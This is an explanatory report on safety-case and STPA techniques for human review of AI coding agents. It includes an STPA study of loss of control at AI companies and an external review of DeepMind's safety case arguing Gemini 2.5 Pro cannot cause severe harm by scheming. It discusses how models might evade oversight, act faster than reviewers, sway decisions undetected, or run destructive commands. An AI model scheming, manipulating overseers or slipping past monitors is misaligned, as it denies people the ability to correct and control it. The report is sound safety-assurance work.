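SCSC also uses these terms inconsistently. Its advice on reviewing arguments uses "undercutting" for a challenge to the reasoning, which is close to what Goodenough and his co-authors mean. In its guidance on the dialectic extension, a goal "rebuts" and a solution "undercuts", regardless of what they attack. CG1 would therefore be undercutting under the review advice and a rebuttal under the dialectic guidance. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and plans to resolve it in the next version.

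Authors can keep answered challenges in the final diagram or store them elsewhere. The company would have good reason to keep CG1 visible even if the refused prompts turned out to be harmless, because that answer would apply only to one version of the agent and the work it did in the trial. If a new version began to propose riskier commands, a reviewer could see from the diagram that CG1 needed to be answered again.

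## The human reviewer in an STPA hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the system, rather than from a written argument as GSN and eliminative argumentation do, so engineers can use it before anyone has claimed that the system is safe. They model the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and work out how each command could lead to harm. In a model of the invented company, a developer who answers permission prompts is one of the controllers. The analyst has to specify what the developer can do, what they know and how quickly they must act.

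### Accidents without a broken part

Many hazard analysis techniques look for parts that could fail and estimate how likely each failure is. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that these techniques miss accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. When its legs unfolded, their sensors briefly gave a false signal. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

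Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as a problem of control. A controller takes control actions to keep a process within safe limits, and uses feedback to track what the process is doing. It chooses those actions using its process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. The lander's software had a false process model, and a person can have one too. Even if the agent, the prompt and the shell all work as designed, a developer might read the prompt, form a wrong belief about which database the command will change, and approve the command.

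An STPA analysis has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. They then list the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in the environment.
2. **Control structure.** They draw the controllers, the control actions available to each, and the feedback each receives.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, they look for circumstances in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or getting its duration wrong would lead to a hazard.
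4. **Loss scenarios.** They explain why a controller might take an unsafe control action, and why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

In the third step, analysts can't drop an unsafe control action just because a safeguard should catch it, since in the worst case the safeguard fails. The analysts therefore keep "the agent runs a command that deletes live data" on the company's list even though developers can refuse the command, and they must examine the developers' refusals separately.

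### Where analysts record assumptions

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to document their assumptions during the four steps, along with the losses, the control structure diagram, and each unsafe control action. A later chapter, on early signs of rising risk, gives a fuller list of places to look for assumptions, including the system's operating environment, the control structure, the loss scenarios, and the limitations of each safety control.

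The chapter's main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Some of its recorded assumptions are about the surroundings, such as that all aircraft carry working transponders, and others are about people. Pilots can turn off the instructions and keep only the warnings, so that TCAS does not distract them at critical moments. The recorded assumption is that they will do this only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways. Developers make a similar choice when they turn on automatic approval to avoid interruptions, and a company that allows this needs a similar assumption about when they will do it.

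Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after assumptions of this kind had become false. The air traffic control center was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not followed this rule at night. The designers of TCAS also assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow its instructions over a ground controller's when the two conflicted. The airline involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. A diagram of the intended arrangement would not have shown these failures.

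An assumption in STPA is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. It is attached to a hazard, a safety control or a scenario, whereas an assumption node in GSN is attached to a claim. Leveson and Thomas expect the organization to enforce the assumption through the design or check it during operation.

An STPA assumption can therefore matter for safety even if a particular argument doesn't depend on it. For example, if the company also analyzed leaks, it might record the assumption that developers notice passwords in the agent's output. Its argument about destructive commands would still hold if that assumption were false. To find out which assumptions an argument depends on, a reviewer can apply the negation test to each one in the hazard analysis.

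### The developer, the agent and the shell

Suppose the company analyzes only destructive commands. The loss (L1) is that the company loses data or program code it needs. The hazard (H1) is that its systems carry out a destructive operation on data or code it still needs. H1 leads to L1 if there is no usable backup. Reversing the hazard gives the first safety constraint, that the systems must not carry out such operations. The second is that if one starts anyway, someone must detect it and limit the damage.

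The control structure has two controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agent | Approve (once, or for all similar commands), refuse, interrupt | Prompt text, code changes, log |
| Agent | Shell, which changes files and databases | Run a command | Output of the command |

Listing a control action means only that the designers have provided a way to take it. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming from the diagram that controllers will give the right commands or that anyone will obey them.

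An analyst can find a problem in the structure even before the third step. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The developer is responsible for refusing commands that would destroy needed data. To do that, the developer must know what a command will do, which data it will change, and whether anyone still needs that data. The prompt text may include only the command. The log arrives after the command has run, and the code changes may contain no reference to a database. The company has given the developer a responsibility without all the information needed to carry it out.

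The table leaves out the program that displays each prompt and holds the command until the developer answers. Analysts normally add intermediate parts like this in the fourth step, to keep the first diagram simple.

### Unsafe control actions for the developer

The developer can take an unsafe control action of each type.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | **U1:** The developer does not interrupt the agent while it is deleting files that the company needs [H1] |
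| Given | **U2:** The developer approves a command that will delete needed records from the live customer database [H1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | **U3:** The developer interrupts the agent after an irreversible deletion has begun [H1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | **U4:** The developer leaves a standing approval for database commands in force after the agent has moved from the test database to the live one [H1] |

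The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a "don't ask again" approval. An analyst who had listed only single approvals would mark this type "not applicable" and miss U4.

Leveson and Thomas advise that an unsafe control action should describe the actual circumstances that make it unsafe. U2 should therefore not say that "the developer approves a command in the belief that it targets a test system", because the approval may be harmless if the belief is true. The false belief is one possible cause of U2, so it belongs in a loss scenario. Keeping the belief out of U2 also prompts the analyst to look for other causes. For example, the developer may know that the database is live but think the records are obsolete.

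Analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller. For U2, the constraint is that the developer must not approve a command that will delete needed records from the live database. The company could add this constraint to its security policy, but it needs the fourth step to find out whether anyone can obey it.

### A mistaken approval

Here is one loss scenario for U2:

> The agent asks to run `python3 cleanup.py` and describes the command as "Remove old test records". The script reads the name of its database from a settings file. That morning, a colleague changed the file to point to the live customer database. The developer approves the command, and the script deletes customer records.

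The analyst then explains why the developer would do this:

- **Process model:** The developer believes that the script will change the test database.
- **Feedback:** The prompt shows the name of the script but not its contents or the database. The agent's description supports the false belief.
- **Time:** The developer answers in five seconds. Reading the script and finding the settings file would take several minutes.
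- **Competing work:** The developer is trying to fix a fault that customers have reported, and has approved the same command 20 times that week without trouble.

Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in this step is to list separate causes, such as "unclear prompt" and "time pressure", without a scenario that connects them. In this example, a list would not show that the unclear prompt did no harm until the colleague changed the settings file, or that the developer might have opened the file if there had been no deadline.

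The company had been relying on an assumption about the conditions in which developers answer prompts. It can write that assumption as a sentence to check:

> A developer who approves a database command knows which database it will change.

The company could check this assumption by asking developers to name the database immediately after they answer a sample of prompts, then comparing their answers with the databases the commands would change. This assumption is more useful than "developers are careful", because a careful developer could still give the wrong answer if the prompt does not identify the database.

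### An interruption that comes too late

For U3, suppose the agent runs a cleanup script that is on the allow-list, so no prompt appears. The script has an error in a file path and starts deleting design documents that have no backup. The developer is reviewing a colleague's code in another window and believes the agent is still running tests. The log records the deletion promptly, but the developer does not look at it for a minute and a half. The developer interrupts the agent as soon as they see the entry.

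The interruption prevents an irreversible loss only if

f + n + d + s < T,

where f is the time before the log shows the deletion, n is the time before the developer notices it, d is the time the developer takes to decide, and s is the time the agent takes to stop. T is the time between the start of the deletion and the loss of the first file that the company can't restore.

Suppose that f is 1 second, n is 90, d is 3 and s is 1, while T is 4 seconds. The developer's response takes 95 seconds, far longer than T. If the developer had been watching the log and noticed the deletion within one second, the response would still have taken six seconds. Since no realistic amount of attention would make the interruption fast enough, the company has to change something else, for example by taking the script off the allow-list or keeping backups.

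The assumption behind the company's reliance on interruption is:

> A developer who is doing other work can stop any allow-listed command before it destroys something that the company cannot restore.

The company could test this assumption by running a harmless imitation on copied files during an ordinary working day and timing the response. Given the figures above, the assumption is false, even though the developer decided correctly as soon as the information arrived.

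### When approval becomes automatic

Suppose a developer turns on automatic approval. The control structure diagram still shows a developer who can approve, refuse and interrupt, but the developer no longer approves or refuses anything. The diagram is accurate in a narrow sense, since the product still allows both.

An analyst can discover the change to automatic approval in the fourth step of STPA. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider cases in which a controller does not send a control action but other parts of the system respond as if it had. In one of their examples, a faulty valve causes an aircraft's brakes to come on during takeoff, although the braking computer sent no command. Similarly, with automatic approval, the agent runs a command that the developer has not approved. To explain how this could happen, the analyst has to add the program that sits between the developer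 and the agent, and can then find the setting that removes the wait for approval.

If a classifier answers the prompts, the analyst should add it to the diagram as another controller, with its own feedback, process model and unsafe control actions. The developer's main control action is then choosing the mode. This adds a scenario in which the developer does not know that the mode has changed and takes the absence of prompts as a sign that the agent has proposed nothing risky. Something similar happened at Überlingen, where maintenance had disabled the air traffic controller's audible conflict alert without his knowledge.

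An analyst can still miss all this by copying the official procedure. Suppose the company's security policy requires developers to review every command and forbids automatic approval. The analyst draws the approval as the policy describes it and writes scenarios about developers who approve the wrong command. The analyst also concludes from the policy that a command could not run as if someone had approved it when no one had. But the policy only describes how developers are supposed to work, and the analyst would need to check the settings on their computers to see whether they work that way.

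An analyst who stops after the third step could miss it too, because U2 covers only approvals that the developer gives. Leveson and Thomas warn that operators may turn off safety devices to work more efficiently, and they list unused controls among the causes of accidents. But the warning helps only if the analyst looks at how developers actually use the agent.

### Loss of control at AI companies

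Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyzed a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. The company is generic, reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm.

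Carlucci and colleagues model a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, which changes the company's code. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent. This is the right action when the agent is producing harmful output, but it becomes an unsafe control action if it comes after the harm. They give two scenarios. In one, the team recognizes the danger but the company takes too long to decide. In the other, the warning reaches the team late or not at all. Delay can therefore make an otherwise valid control action fail, as it did in the scenario for U3.

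In a document that Carlucci and colleagues cite, OpenAI reports that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. That delay could be short enough to catch a pattern of bad behavior that develops over days, but it is too long to stop a deletion that takes four seconds. One of the study's constraints is that oversight must work faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. Otherwise, the system must slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up. A permission prompt is one way to hold an action.

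Carlucci and colleagues derived the finding about delay from a model, without operational data, and they say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also decline to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. Their analysis gives a company good reason to measure its own delays, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often those delays would prevent an intervention from working.

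The study also lists ways an interruption could fail even when it comes quickly. Processes the agent started may keep running after someone shuts the agent down. If the agent is replacing a set of files, someone may interrupt it after it has deleted the old files but before it has written the new ones. In that case, the interruption causes the damage, so the company's analysis of U3 should include interruptions that are quick but badly timed.

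Carlucci and colleagues assume that a person must usually approve any command that is not on an allow-list, but none of the seven control actions in their STPA analysis is an approval or a refusal. Their engineer can shut down the agent, send it instructions or change its permissions. The analysis therefore has no unsafe control action in which someone approves a harmful command. The researchers deliberately kept the model simple, and they cover approvals elsewhere in the study, where they range from careful evaluation to a reflex. That part uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. But a reader who saw only the STPA tables would not learn that the system depends on human approval.

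*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts AI-specific cues for finding the causes of lost control. It concentrates on a simple control structure and, by its own account, does not fully address systems with several agents or those in which people and AI act together as the controller. The second limitation affects the company if a classifier answers most prompts and passes the rest to a developer. The analyst would then have to consider, for instance, whether developers become less careful because they expect the classifier to have caught anything dangerous.

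### Dependence on the analyst and the diagram

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods and argue that STPA makes the analysts' judgments open to inspection. This is a reasonable defence of judgments that appear in the diagram, such as the direction of an arrow, but a reviewer will find it harder to notice that an arrow is missing.

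Leveson and Thomas also say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. If an analyst labels a control action as feedback, for example, they will overlook it in the third step, but in the fourth they will examine what happens when that feedback is missing or late. This protects against wrong labels but not omissions. An analyst who drew the developer and the agent as a single box called "development team" would not examine any approval between the two in either step.

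Another objection is that the method offers little specific guidance on human controllers. Leveson and Thomas treat people the same way as other parts of the system, which has the advantage that nobody can exempt the developer from scrutiny. They also note that training, procedures and past experience shape a person's decisions, and that a controller may ignore correct feedback while busy with another task. But these remarks do not help an analyst judge how likely a developer is to approve the fortieth prompt of the day without reading it. The company needs measurements of how reviewers perform to make that judgment.

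Some users found the fourth step ad hoc, and John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, later developed a more structured version in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024). It sorts scenarios into four classes by where control breaks down. For U2, the four classes are as follows.

| Class | Where control breaks down | Scenario at the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller's behavior | The prompt correctly shows that the command will delete live records, and the developer approves it |
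| 2 | The feedback | The command will delete live records, but the prompt does not make this clear |
| 3 | The path from the controller to the process | The developer does not approve the command, but the agent receives an approval |
| 4 | The process | The agent receives no approval, but deletes the records anyway |

Analysts fill in all four classes before they look for detailed causes. They then ask why each could happen, both when something fails and when everything works as specified. Automatic approval is a cause in class 3, so an analyst who fills in the whole table has to consider whether the agent could receive an approval that the developer did not give.

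Thomas also breaks down the controller's behavior into parts that apply to people as well as machines: responsibilities, beliefs, how new information changes those beliefs, decision rules, current state and other inputs. A belief may be false because the controller started with a wrong default, or because the controller updated it wrongly, too late or not at all. In the cleanup scenario, the developer's belief about the database was true until the colleague changed the settings file, and nothing then corrected it. Describing the error this way, rather than as carelessness, suggests a remedy: alerting the developer when the target changes.

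Analysts can also ask people who know the system. Thomas reports that in one real project, such experts supplied causes for a scenario in under 15 minutes. At the company, these people would include the developers, who know whether they use automatic approval.

Thomas reports that in every application so far, including work on nuclear power, spacecraft, aircraft and cars, the structured approach found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He also says it makes the results depend less on who does the analysis, though it has more rules and takes longer to teach. These are his own observations as the method's developer. Any careful second look might have found some of the new scenarios, so it is unclear how much the four classes themselves contributed.

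The classes also depend on the diagram, because analysts generate them from the unsafe control actions they have already found. Carlucci and colleagues used this approach to produce about 250 scenarios with a language model's help. Their control structure had no approval, so they had no unsafe approval from which to generate the four classes. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check that each controller has the control actions it needs to meet its responsibilities. That check would expose the missing approval if someone had listed approving commands as one of the engineer's responsibilities.

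## An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Their argument rests partly on a comparison to human employees and the premise that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that DeepMind had stated this premise without supporting it.

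### The comparison with employees

DeepMind's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had aims its developers did not intend. As the reviewers report it, the argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

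Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to know and use facts about AI models and the setting it is running in. DeepMind gave the model tasks designed to require these abilities in order to show what it lacked.

Human oversight matters to the argument because it determines how much stealth a model would need. DeepMind's reasoning, with the premises that the reviewers identified in it, runs as follows:

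- People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.
- The company will oversee AI systems at least as closely as it oversees people.
- AI systems are similar enough to people, in the ways that matter for oversight, for the comparison to hold.
- A misaligned AI would therefore need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.

The words "top human-level" reflect an exception to the claim about people. In the paper's text, DeepMind asserts only that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. To do either under comparable oversight, an AI would have to be as skilled as those few employees.

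To apply the negation test, suppose an employee of ordinary skill could cause severe harm despite the usual oversight. A model could then be dangerous even if it fell well short of the best humans at stealth, and the same DeepMind test results would no longer show that it was safe.

The conclusion could hold without the premise about human oversight, because DeepMind needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities. If severe harm requires situational awareness and the model has none, its stealth doesn't matter. But the reviewers found this part of the argument weak too. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness posed the same kind of problem, in which the model had to realize that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers also argued that a model with only one of the abilities might cause severe harm, for example because its users had already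 given it information it would otherwise have to work out. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, which would require the stealth threshold and the oversight premise behind it.

The top claim may depend on oversight even more heavily. It covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, although most of the paper is about harm through scheming. After DeepMind clarified its intent, the reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate and that DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Oversight would then also have to catch harm that the model isn't trying to hide. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, which requires neither stealth nor situational awareness, a coding agent changes the configuration of a Google service, the automated checks pass, and a human reviewer approves the change without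 noticing that it makes an outage more likely.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before.

The reviewers first read DeepMind's paper separately and listed their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then examined the scope of the claim, checked the logic, worked out how the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the test results. Two of them went through every element of the argument, taking one branch each and then criticizing each other's work. They labeled each defeater by the node it challenged, so D1.1.1.2-1 is the first defeater of claim C1.1.1.2. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify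 its conclusion.

DeepMind had not published a model of the system it was assuring, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drew one with 11 components, including the agent's tools, memory, monitors and logs. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11, the language model. The reviewers also distinguished three human jobs that "oversight" can refer to: deciding what the system should do, examining its outputs or alerts, and stepping in to block an action or shut the system down. An organization could fill one of these jobs and not another, for example by having someone read every alert without giving them the authority to stop anything.

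### The doubts about oversight

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already identified 10. Six of the 20 concern the claims that lead to the stealth threshold, and DeepMind had identified five of those.

| Defeater | Doubt | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| D1.1.1.1-1 | A model with a superhuman ability, such as coding, may cause harm without triggering oversight | DeepMind |
| D1.1.1.1-2 | A model may act too fast for people to oversee | DeepMind |
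| D1.1.1.1-3 | AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than people do, and so need less stealth | DeepMind |
| D1.1.1.2-1 | DeepMind assumes that oversight works and gives no evidence | Reviewers |
| D1.1.1.3-1 | Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, especially if people must review large volumes of AI-written code | DeepMind |
| D1.1.1.3-2 | Economic incentives may lead the developer to use weaker oversight | DeepMind |

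The one the reviewers added, D1.1.1.2-1, is the most basic. DeepMind's diagram contains the claim "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modeling, worked examples, case studies or data. The closest they found was the short paragraph about what oversight of employees had historically prevented, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

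Under the same label, the external reviewers list several ways oversight could fail. Human overseers may get tired, give approvals late, or lack the context to tell scheming from normal behavior. Automated monitors may have blind spots, and safeguards that seem separate may fail together. Most of these doubts are about overseeing an AI, so DeepMind could not remove them just by showing that it oversees its employees well. They would be easier to answer if each were a separate defeater. The external reviewers want evidence of how well people and monitors perform in realistic, adversarial conditions.

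The reviewers suggest remedies for the last two doubts in the table. For D1.1.1.3-1, DeepMind could argue that its oversight of AI will be at least as strong as its oversight of people. For D1.1.1.3-2, it could limit the claim to an environment with specified oversight mechanisms and treat the safety case as not applying where those are missing. Someone would then have to check that this condition holds, as with "supervised use" at the invented company.

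DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable. They objected that it did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable, both of which Assurance 2.0 requires.

### The counter-case on human oversight

One of the three counter-cases is about human oversight and has five grounds. The reviewers published it as a prose summary, without the full diagrams they had drawn for two of the counter-cases.

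First, DeepMind described "default oversight" only in general terms. It did not define who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how quickly someone can intervene, how a concern reaches a person with authority, or how anyone would shut the system down. It also did not specify which tasks the model would do, with which tools, or how many copies would run at once. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An analyst could not draw an STPA control structure from this description, or compare the time a person needs to intervene with the time available.

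The reviewers also say DeepMind asserted its human baseline without demonstrating it, and cite three incidents in which organizations suffered severe harm despite ordinary oversight.

Their next reason is that AI systems differ from employees in ways that affect oversight. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale, produce more than people can realistically review, and have narrow abilities that their reviewers do not understand. Copies of one model also share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas a company's employees do not usually all have the same flaw.

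The fourth ground is that oversight will probably be weaker in practice than DeepMind assumes. Companies have economic reasons to relax it, review capacity is unlikely to keep up with AI output, and people examine a system less closely as they come to trust it. Claude Code users' habits of approving by reflex and skipping prompts fit this prediction, but Claude Code is another company's product, and the reviewers had no data on how DeepMind's own staff oversee its models.

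The last ground is that human oversight fails in predictable ways. People defer to automated systems, tire of alerts, work under time pressure, and misunderstand what an agent can reach. A model's outputs can also manipulate them. On this point, the reviewers cite DeepMind's own results from a test of what it calls decision sabotage. They report that current models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

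That figure is the most direct evidence in the counter-case, but the reviewers do not describe the participants or the decisions, so it is not an estimate of how often DeepMind's employees would approve a harmful action. Elsewhere they call the same test a poor measure of stealth, because persuasion or time pressure could also explain the result. This objection matters less for the premise about oversight, because oversight has failed if people make the wrong decision for either of those reasons.

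The reviewers add that oversight may change over time. If AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logging software used on later models, those safeguards are no longer independent of the systems they are supposed to check.

### Three incidents as counterexamples

The reviewers needed a definition of severe harm to test whether people under ordinary oversight can cause it, but DeepMind's safety case did not contain one. In a separate paper, the company had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set their own threshold at losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, a law about advanced AI, and on British guidance for assessing security risks.

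| Incident | Loss | More than $1 billion? | Deliberate? | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An estimated $5.4 billion among Fortune 500 companies | Yes | No | The company describes no human check of the faulty update |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Just over $460 million | No | No | No second person checked the installation, and staff did not act on warning emails |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | Yes | Yes | Staff received alerts and accepted the trader's explanations |

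CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world, about 8.5 million of them according to the reviewers. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports the insurer Parametrix's estimate of the loss, which is well above the reviewers' threshold.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the cause. The update required the software to read a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. An automated validator also expected 21 inputs, so it then approved the update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update because of its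 earlier tests, its trust in the validator and its previous successful releases. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes and only later began sending such updates to a few machines first.

The CrowdStrike incident refutes the literal claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. But neither of CrowdStrike's accounts describes a person examining the update before its release, so the incident shows that a company's ordinary controls can fail, but not that a harmful change can get past an attentive human reviewer.

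Knight Capital was a broker that traded shares automatically. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and in 45 minutes it bought and sold more than 397 million shares. The loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so the incident does not meet their definition.

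The Knight case is still useful evidence about human review. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff did see large positions building up in one account at the opening. But the monitoring tool relied entirely on people to notice a problem. It did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and its reports were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Staff did not have the information or the automatic controls they needed to stop the orders quickly.

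The incident at Société Générale is the hardest to interpret. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, took enormous unauthorized positions and hid them. The bank's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes hundreds of fictitious transactions and seven uses of forged emails. This appears to support DeepMind, because he needed stealth to cause a loss that large.

The same report describes weak oversight. Kerviel had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007, when he began building his largest positions. His next manager did not analyze his earnings or positions in detail, and the inspectors concluded that regular use of two standard tools would have exposed the fraud. Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* says that the trades set off 93 alerts and that staff were too ready to accept his explanations. In 2016, a French appeals court found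 him only "partially responsible" for the losses and cited deficiencies in the bank's oversight, according to Euronews' *French court cuts damages owed by rogue trader Jerome Kerviel* (2016).

The Kerviel case helps the reviewers as a clear example of an employee who deliberately caused severe harm under a large company's normal oversight, but it also hurts their argument because it doesn't show that he could have done so without stealth. Their narrower claim, that none of the three incidents involved covert behavior at the level of the most skilled humans, is more defensible. Kerviel put a lot of effort into concealment, but routine checks would have been enough to catch him.

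None of the incidents combines severe harm, deliberate action and little concealment, the combination that would most directly refute DeepMind's reasoning about sabotage. The reviewers have a good answer to the objection that accidents like CrowdStrike's are irrelevant, because the validator examined what was in the update and not why someone had written it, so a deliberate error of the same kind would also have passed. Employees may rarely make such errors on purpose because they fear punishment, but that would weaken the comparison with AI, since nobody has shown that the threat of punishment restrains a model in the same way.

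One counterexample refutes "cannot" but not "rarely", and three incidents chosen because oversight failed do not show how often it succeeds. DeepMind could make the weaker claim instead, but it would then have to estimate how rare such failures are and allow for the much larger number of actions that AI agents take.

### A stated premise with unstated details

DeepMind's premise about people is stated but unsupported. It appears in the diagram, and DeepMind named evidence for it. In GSN terms, it resembles a goal whose solution cites a document nobody can find. A reviewer who checked that each item of evidence existed would find the problem without having to infer a missing premise.

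The phrase "default oversight" leaves several premises about human review unstated, such as that someone with the authority to block a harmful action will see it in time. A reader who disagrees with the general claim therefore can't tell which part of the review arrangement to investigate.

DeepMind's framing of its argument may have made these details easy to leave out. The reviewers noticed that DeepMind presents an inability argument, which is about what a model cannot do, but that its discussion of oversight suggests a control argument, which is about safeguards that would stop the model. Someone writing about a model's abilities has little reason to describe the people watching it, even though in this case which abilities count as dangerous depends on those people.

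### Whether the case supported a decision

How serious these gaps are depends on what DeepMind used the safety case for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe. If DeepMind intended the paper as research into how to write such arguments, leaving out the details of its oversight would be a much smaller fault.

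The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a short public document about the model, cites the safety case. But DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that DeepMind uses evaluations in its release decisions and that it tested the model for deceptive alignment, which is closely related to scheming. This makes it likely that related test results reached the people who decided on the release, but it does not show that they relied on the argument about oversight.

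Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also praise the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations. They commend DeepMind for publishing those evaluations and consider the case more open about its own possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing advanced models. They attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field and say that their counter-cases do not try to show that severe harm will occur. DeepMind may have detailed oversight procedures, and good evidence for them, that it has not published. The company had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review, but the reviewers report no response.

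The reviewers end with recommendations for developers, several of which apply to human review. A developer should specify who will use the model, how much autonomy it will have, and which oversight and escalation procedures apply. It should give reviewers logs, monitor outputs, examples of failures or near misses, and evidence that the controls were actually in use. If some of this is confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The reviewers also recommend that the company, rather than named employees, be the author of a safety case that supports a deployment decision, because the company is responsible for the decision and because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

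## How well the techniques find unstated premises

Published safety arguments contain faults that their authors missed, and at least one company reports finding more such faults after it began asking for doubts. It is harder to show that a particular technique finds unstated premises that a careful reader would overlook. Much of the evidence comes from small studies, companies describing their own work, and researchers demonstrating methods they invented.

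### What each kind of study can show

A controlled comparison would be the best evidence of how well a technique finds unstated premises. Researchers could take several safety arguments, remove from each a premise that its conclusion depends on, and give the arguments to two similar groups of reviewers, only one of which used the technique. If the group using the technique found more of the missing premises, the technique would probably be the reason.

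A case study, which applies a method to a real argument, can show that people using the method found a fault, but not that they would have missed the fault without the method. For example, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found an unsupported premise about human oversight, but an ordinary reader might have noticed it too, because it was in DeepMind's diagram.

Practitioners' reports show that a technique can be used in a real organization, but they usually come from people who chose the technique and want it to succeed. For example, Thomas reported that his own structured version of STPA found overlooked scenarios in every application.

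Illustrations by a method's developers are the weakest evidence, because the developers pick the example and often know what is missing from it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a standard form for recording a defeater, with fields for who raised it and what it assumes. The paper reports that the form exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies, but it leaves tests with other users to future work. The invented company's trial, also an illustration, shows how each technique might lead someone to the human-review premise, but not how often it would.

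### Two readers and three safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published arguments. One supports a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, one is about storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and one is about managing European airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers separately read each argument and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a combined list.

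| Safety argument | Reader A | Reader B | Combined list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Single airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

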